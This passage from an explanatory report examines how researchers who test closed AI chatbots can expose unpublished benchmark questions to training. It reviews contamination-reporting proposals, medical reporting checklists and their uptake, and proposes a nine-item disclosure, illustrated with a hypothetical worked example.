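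The pharmacologist could apply the same idea to her exam by adding an irrelevant detail to every question and changing it for each provider. In the copy for ChatGPT, the patient taking simvastatin might keep geese, and in the copy for Gemini he might repair clocks. She would keep a third set of details to herself. A year later, she would show a new model each question with the detail removed and ask it to fill in the blank. Unlike a canary string at the top of a file, the detail is part of the question, so anyone who copies the question will probably copy the detail too.

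If the model could guess a detail correctly one time in a hundred, she would expect about two correct guesses in 200 questions. Ten correct answers for the ChatGPT details and two for the private set would be strong evidence that the model had learned from the ChatGPT copy. She would still have to be sure that nobody had published that copy or sent it elsewhere.

The method has a serious drawback, because the researcher must expose her questions to find out whether the provider trains on them. It also depends on the model memorising small details, which is unlikely after a single encounter, so a lack of hits would not show that the provider had left her questions out of the training data. The method cannot help with the items that researchers sent to ChatGPT in 2023, because those items had no such marks.

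## What a paper must report to show whether it exposed a benchmark

Without such marks, readers have to judge exposure from what the paper reports. Balloccu and colleagues surveyed 212 papers and found the prompts in 192 (91%) and a usable repository of code or data in 113 (53%). Only 29 of the 70 peer-reviewed papers (about 40%) and 33 of the 142 preprints (23%) identified the model version.

The survey team wanted to know whether other researchers could repeat the experiments, but exposure depends on other facts. A paper from mid-2023 could print every prompt, share its data and name GPT-4 as the model without saying whether the questions went through the ChatGPT website or the API, which at that time determined whether OpenAI could train on them. Shared code sometimes shows which route was used, because a script that calls the official API looks different from one that uses an unofficial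 wrapper. But the code won't show whether the researchers' organisation had agreed to share its API data.

Researchers who used the website generally identified the model version by giving the dates of their experiment, which readers can match with the provider's terms in force at the time. But 150 of the 212 papers gave neither a version nor dates.

Papers can also make it hard to tell how many questions the researchers sent. Balloccu and colleagues found that papers often gave the size of the full dataset in a prominent table and the size of the sample in a footnote or an appendix. A reader who stops at the table could overestimate the number of exposed questions many times over.

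### Refusing to test, or choosing a safer route

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that researchers refuse to evaluate a closed model until its provider lets them exclude test data from training. Without that exclusion, a single test can make even brand-new questions unreliable for evaluating later models.

The proposal depends on a "presumption of contamination," which means that if a provider could be training on the data, researchers should assume that it is. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to reuse a test, because discarding a clean question does less harm than trusting a contaminated one. But the presumption isn't evidence that any particular model trained on the questions, and a paper could not cite it to show that a score was inflated.

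Jacovi and colleagues also assume that everyone involved is sincere. They reason that developers want clean tests to prove their models are good, so a refusal to test should push them to offer controls. The history of OpenAI's terms only partly supports this. OpenAI exempted API data from training before the proposal appeared, and paying customers may have influenced that decision more than benchmark makers did.

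For researchers who can't wait, Jacovi and colleagues suggest inexpensive, single-use questions. Researchers can make these by turning a question into a template. The pharmacologist could write a dosing problem in which the patient's weight and the drug's strength change with every test, and a program works out the new answer. She would give all the models in one test the same version, then retire it. Templates take a lot of work and suit only some kinds of question.

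In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues found no guarantee that ChatGPT's website or Bard, the predecessor of the Gemini app, would keep users' inputs out of training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all offer at least one way to keep test items out of training. Under today's terms, the rule would forbid few tests outright and would mostly require researchers to use an account that excludes their inputs from training.

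Balloccu and colleagues advise researchers to read the provider's current data policy before planning a test, access the model in a way that does not leak data, and report any leak that happens anyway. They also recommend using open models where possible, partly because the provider of a closed model can change its data policy at any time.

Neither proposal stops other people from exposing a dataset. Jacovi and colleagues call this the greatest weakness of their rule, because one uninformed person can send the same questions to a closed model. They suggest putting warnings on the dataset's web page and in the file, and using a licence that forbids sending test data to closed models without exclusion controls. They also point out that paid annotators might secretly paste new questions into ChatGPT to save work. The questions would then be exposed before the benchmark's makers had tested anything,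 and no paper would mention it.

### Cost, skill and promises that outsiders cannot check

Balloccu and colleagues concede that some researchers cannot afford an API and that others, especially outside computer science, may find it too hard to learn. These researchers can now turn off training in ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app without paying or writing code. Balloccu and colleagues had already pointed to OpenAI's opt-out portal in January 2024 for people who had to use the website.

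Free API options need more care because they often expose the questions. With Google, though, a researcher may be able to protect a small test at little or no cost by activating a billing account.

Some studies have to test the consumer product. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* tested five chatbots through their official websites on questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. The researchers wanted to compare the products people use, not the models behind them. Researchers doing this kind of study can still turn off the training setting and record that they did so.

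All these precautions depend on the provider keeping its promises. Jacovi and colleagues assume that providers are sincere, but even a sincere company can make mistakes, as Anthropic did when it misdescribed which ARC-AGI-1 data it had used in training. A written promise still reduces the risk, because a provider that trained on protected conversations would break its terms with its own customers and gain very little from a few hundred benchmark questions.

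Researchers with questions too valuable to risk exposing can run an open model on their own machines. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, rate this as the most secure way to handle data, because nothing leaves the researchers' computers. But it takes more technical skill than any other method, and it doesn't show how well a closed model would do.

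### Developers' own reports of overlap

Providers could remove some of the doubt themselves. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that developers who publish scores on public test sets should also publish either their training data or a measure of how much of each test appears in it. They compare this to the confidence intervals statisticians are expected to report with their results. They count the questions researchers send during testing as one source of overlap.

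The researchers examined the leading models of 30 developers, using results from before September 2024, and found that nine developers met their standard. Four had open training data that anyone could search. The other five, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 3.1, had published an analysis. Google fell short because it described its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro in too little detail, and Anthropic because it had published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of the nine qualified only after the researchers contacted companies about their scores.

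The standard was low because the researchers did not judge how well each developer had measured overlap. GPT-4 passed, although the same paper cites the model's failure on recent Codeforces problems as a sign that OpenAI had overlooked contamination. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index later scored a different group of 13 companies and found that none disclosed overlap adequately.

Developers usually measure overlap by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. This can raise false alarms, because different questions can share the same wording. Many questions in the LSAT, the American law school admission test, contain the phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list", so a match may mean only that the training data contains similar questions. The search also misses translations, summaries and paraphrases, including questions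 that researchers reworded in a chat.

Training has several stages, and Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note that public reports are often unclear about which data each stage used. A figure for the web text alone would not cover conversations the provider later used in tuning.

Developers can also check for overlap only with tests they know about. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a provider receiving unpublished questions cannot tell that they belong to a future benchmark. The pharmacologist's exam would not appear in an overlap report unless she told the company about it, so later researchers who want to use her exam depend on what she reports.

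### What the medical checklists ask for

Medical researchers have several checklists for reporting tests of language models. One, MI-CLEAR-LLM, first appeared in 2024 and was mainly for studies that used web chatbots. Park (2024) asked for the model's name, version and manufacturer and the exact date of the queries. In the 2025 update, which has eight categories, Park and colleagues ask whether researchers used a chatbot, an API or a model on their own machines, and why. They also ask how many rounds of testing went into the prompts and whether the researchers entered the questions together or one after another.

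These items would help a reader judge exposure, but the checklist omits the type of account and the training setting. Its comparison of access routes gives the same data-security warning for chatbots and APIs, because both send data to outside servers. That warning is sensible for patient records, but it leaves out the difference in training terms, which matters for test questions. The update recommends an API for standalone questions, but only because earlier messages in a chat can influence later answers.

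The item on test data covers only exposure before the study: whether the questions overlapped with the model's training data, and whether questions taken from the internet might have been in it. As an example, Park and colleagues quote one study's argument that GPT-4 was unlikely to have trained on the study's questions because the public could not access them. As with the private orthopaedics exams, this argument supports only the study's own scores. Later researchers also need to know whether the study then gave those questions to OpenAI.

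Another example in the update shows why a range of dates may not be enough. A team reported using GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude between 29 April and 15 May 2024. Google changed its developer terms on 14 May. If the team had used a paid Gemini API account, questions sent up to 13 May would have been exposed and those sent later would have been protected, so a reader would need a date for each batch.

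CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The study of dietary advice followed it and lists the model identifiers, access routes, and query dates and location among the details it reported. Reporting the location is useful because Google's rules for its unpaid API differ between Boston and Zurich. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* says CHART emphasises how researchers developed their prompts and saved the replies. Neither study's summary of CHART mentions the account's plan or training setting.

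Researchers can apply CHART to tests run through an API or a website. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* used models available through APIs and recorded the access routes and testing dates during the work. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* used the official websites, from Tianjin in July 2026. For a website test, the month and city would not be enough to establish whether the questions were exposed, because that also depends on each account.

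TRIPOD-LLM is a broader guideline for medical studies, with 19 main items and 50 subitems according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which compares several checklists. Researchers following TRIPOD-LLM should report the model's name, version and last training date, the sources and date range of the text used for training and testing, and the date they ran a closed model. The table compares the three checklists.

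| | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | CHART, as these studies describe it | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Yes, with the reason for choosing it | Yes | Only as part of how the researchers produced the output |
| Account type or plan | No | Not mentioned | No |
| Dates of the test | Yes, for closed models | Yes, with the location | Yes, for closed models |
| Training setting | No | Not mentioned | No |
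| Independence of test data | Yes, including possible earlier exposure on the web | Not mentioned | Sources and date range of the text |
| Pilot prompts | Number of rounds and earlier versions | How researchers developed the prompts | Details of prompt engineering |

A newer guideline, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), includes the model's name, developer, version, release date and knowledge cutoff in item 1.1 of its form. It includes the date of access only if the model has no official release date. These details may be enough to identify a model, but readers need the test date in every case to know which terms applied.

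Following a checklist can also expose a benchmark. MI-CLEAR-LLM encourages researchers to publish a complete record of their prompts. For an unpublished exam, that record would put every question on the web. Jacovi and colleagues recommend putting test data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. People can still open the file, but a crawler collects only scrambled text. In the paper itself, researchers could print the instructions and leave out the questions.

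### How often studies report these details

Two reviews counted how many medical studies gave the details that these checklists require. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) covered 159 studies published in leading medical journals between November 2022 and June 2024. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covered 246 radiology studies published by the end of 2024.

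| Detail reported | Ko and colleagues, 159 studies | Suh and colleagues, 246 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Access route | 52.8% | 25.2% (mentioned API use) |
| Date of the queries | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Model version | 96.9% | 27.6% (exact version) |
| Full prompts | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| How researchers developed the prompts | 46.5% | not counted |
| Whether the test data were independent | 13.2% | not counted |

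The version figures probably differ so much because Suh and colleagues counted only exact versions, while the other review seems to have accepted a general name such as GPT-4.

Of the 159 studies in the review by Ko and colleagues, 84 gave their access route. Of those 84, 55 had used a public chat interface, and some had used more than one route. Chat interfaces were therefore still common in leading journals more than a year after OpenAI opened its API to ChatGPT's model. Only 81 studies gave the date of their queries, so at most 81 reported both the route and the date. Neither review counted how many studies reported their training setting.

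The checklists brought no visible early improvement. Suh and colleagues compared 124 studies published before 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM appeared online, with 122 published from that day on. The share that gave an access date went from 37.1% to 34.4%, and the share that mentioned API use from 26.6% to 23.8%, but neither change was statistically significant. The share with full prompts fell significantly, from 51.6% to 30.3%. As Suh and colleagues acknowledge, the review ended only five months after TRIPOD-LLM appeared, and many of the later studies must have been written before their authors could read it. The figures therefore don't show whether checklists work in the longer run.

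### A minimum disclosure

A paper could report the missing facts in a short table or paragraph. The nine items below cover the relevant differences between OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's terms.

| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and product | The company and the service, plus any cloud or routing company in between | Each company has its own terms |
| Route and plan | Website, app, official API or unofficial wrapper; the subscription or workspace; for an API, the billing status and country | Personal, business, paid and unpaid accounts have different defaults |
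| Dates | The date of each batch, and of any later return to the same chat | Terms change, and Anthropic's cover old chats that a user resumes |
| Training setting | On or off, and when someone checked it; for an API, whether the organisation shares data | The setting can override the default |
| Terms in force | The name and date of the policy, with a saved copy | Providers revise their pages |
| Items sent | The number and a list of identifiers, with the number in each chat | Later researchers can leave out the exposed ones |
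| Labels included | Any reference answers in prompts, follow-up messages, grading requests or uploaded files | Answers make an item more useful for training |
| Feedback given | Which replies someone rated | One rating can expose a whole conversation |
| Pilot prompts | All the same facts for the trials before the main test | A careful test may follow a careless trial |

With these facts, a reader can sort each question into one of three groups. If the terms and settings ruled out training on the question, it is *excluded*. If they allowed training, then training is *possible*, so the question is exposed. If the paper leaves out a fact needed to decide between these two, the status is *unknown*.

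A paper that reports only "we used the ChatGPT website in June 2023" belongs in the unknown group, because the researchers may have opted out of having their chats used for training. Balloccu and colleagues counted such papers as exposed, which is reasonable for estimating a total. Anyone who wants to reuse the questions should also treat unknown items as exposed, but a review that reports the two groups separately shows more clearly how much it had to assume.

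### A completed example

Suppose a team of kidney specialists writes 240 questions, publishes none of them, and tests ChatGPT and a Gemini model on them in October 2026. A few weeks earlier, one member had piloted the wording of some of the questions. The team's disclosure could look like this, with the pilot in its own column.

| Item | ChatGPT test | Gemini test | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and product | OpenAI, ChatGPT | Google, Gemini API | Google, Gemini app |
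| Route and plan | Website, personal Plus account | Official API from Boston, billing active | Phone app, personal account |
| Dates | 5–7 October 2026; no chats reopened | 8 October 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| Training setting | Off since 4 October | Logs not shared with Google | Not recorded |
| Terms in force | Copy saved on 5 October | Copy saved on 8 October | No copy saved |
| Items sent | All 240, one per chat | All 240, one per call | Questions 1–20, in one chat |
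| Labels included | None | Reference answers, in separate grading requests | None |
| Feedback given | Thumbs-down on questions 31, 78, 112 and 190 | None | Not recorded |
| **Reader's classification** | **236 excluded, 4 possible** | **240 excluded** | **20 unknown** |

The ratings exposed four questions despite the opt-out, but no more than four, because the team started a new chat for every question.

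Google received all 240 reference answers, but under terms that bar it from training on them. If billing had not been active, the same script would have exposed the whole exam, including the answers.

The September pilot is the main exposure risk. If the Gemini app's "Keep Activity" setting was on that day, all 20 questions are exposed. The researcher can check the setting now, but it may have changed since then.

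Another group could use this disclosure to decide which questions to keep. To test a later OpenAI model, it would drop the four rated questions and keep 236. For a later Google model, it would drop the 20 from the pilot and keep 220. It could give all 240 to a model from Anthropic, which never received any of them. Jacovi and colleagues also consider leaked data still safe for testing other companies' models. However, they would count a model as contaminated if its developer trained it on the output of a model that may have learned the questions.

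Jacovi and colleagues recommend that researchers who accidentally send test data to a closed model disclose the leak publicly, tell whoever maintains the benchmark, and replace the affected questions if possible. They also suggest telling the provider which data belong to a test. The specialists could send OpenAI the dates of the four rated chats and ask it to leave those chats out of training. They don't need to include the questions in the message, and they should certainly leave out the reference answers.
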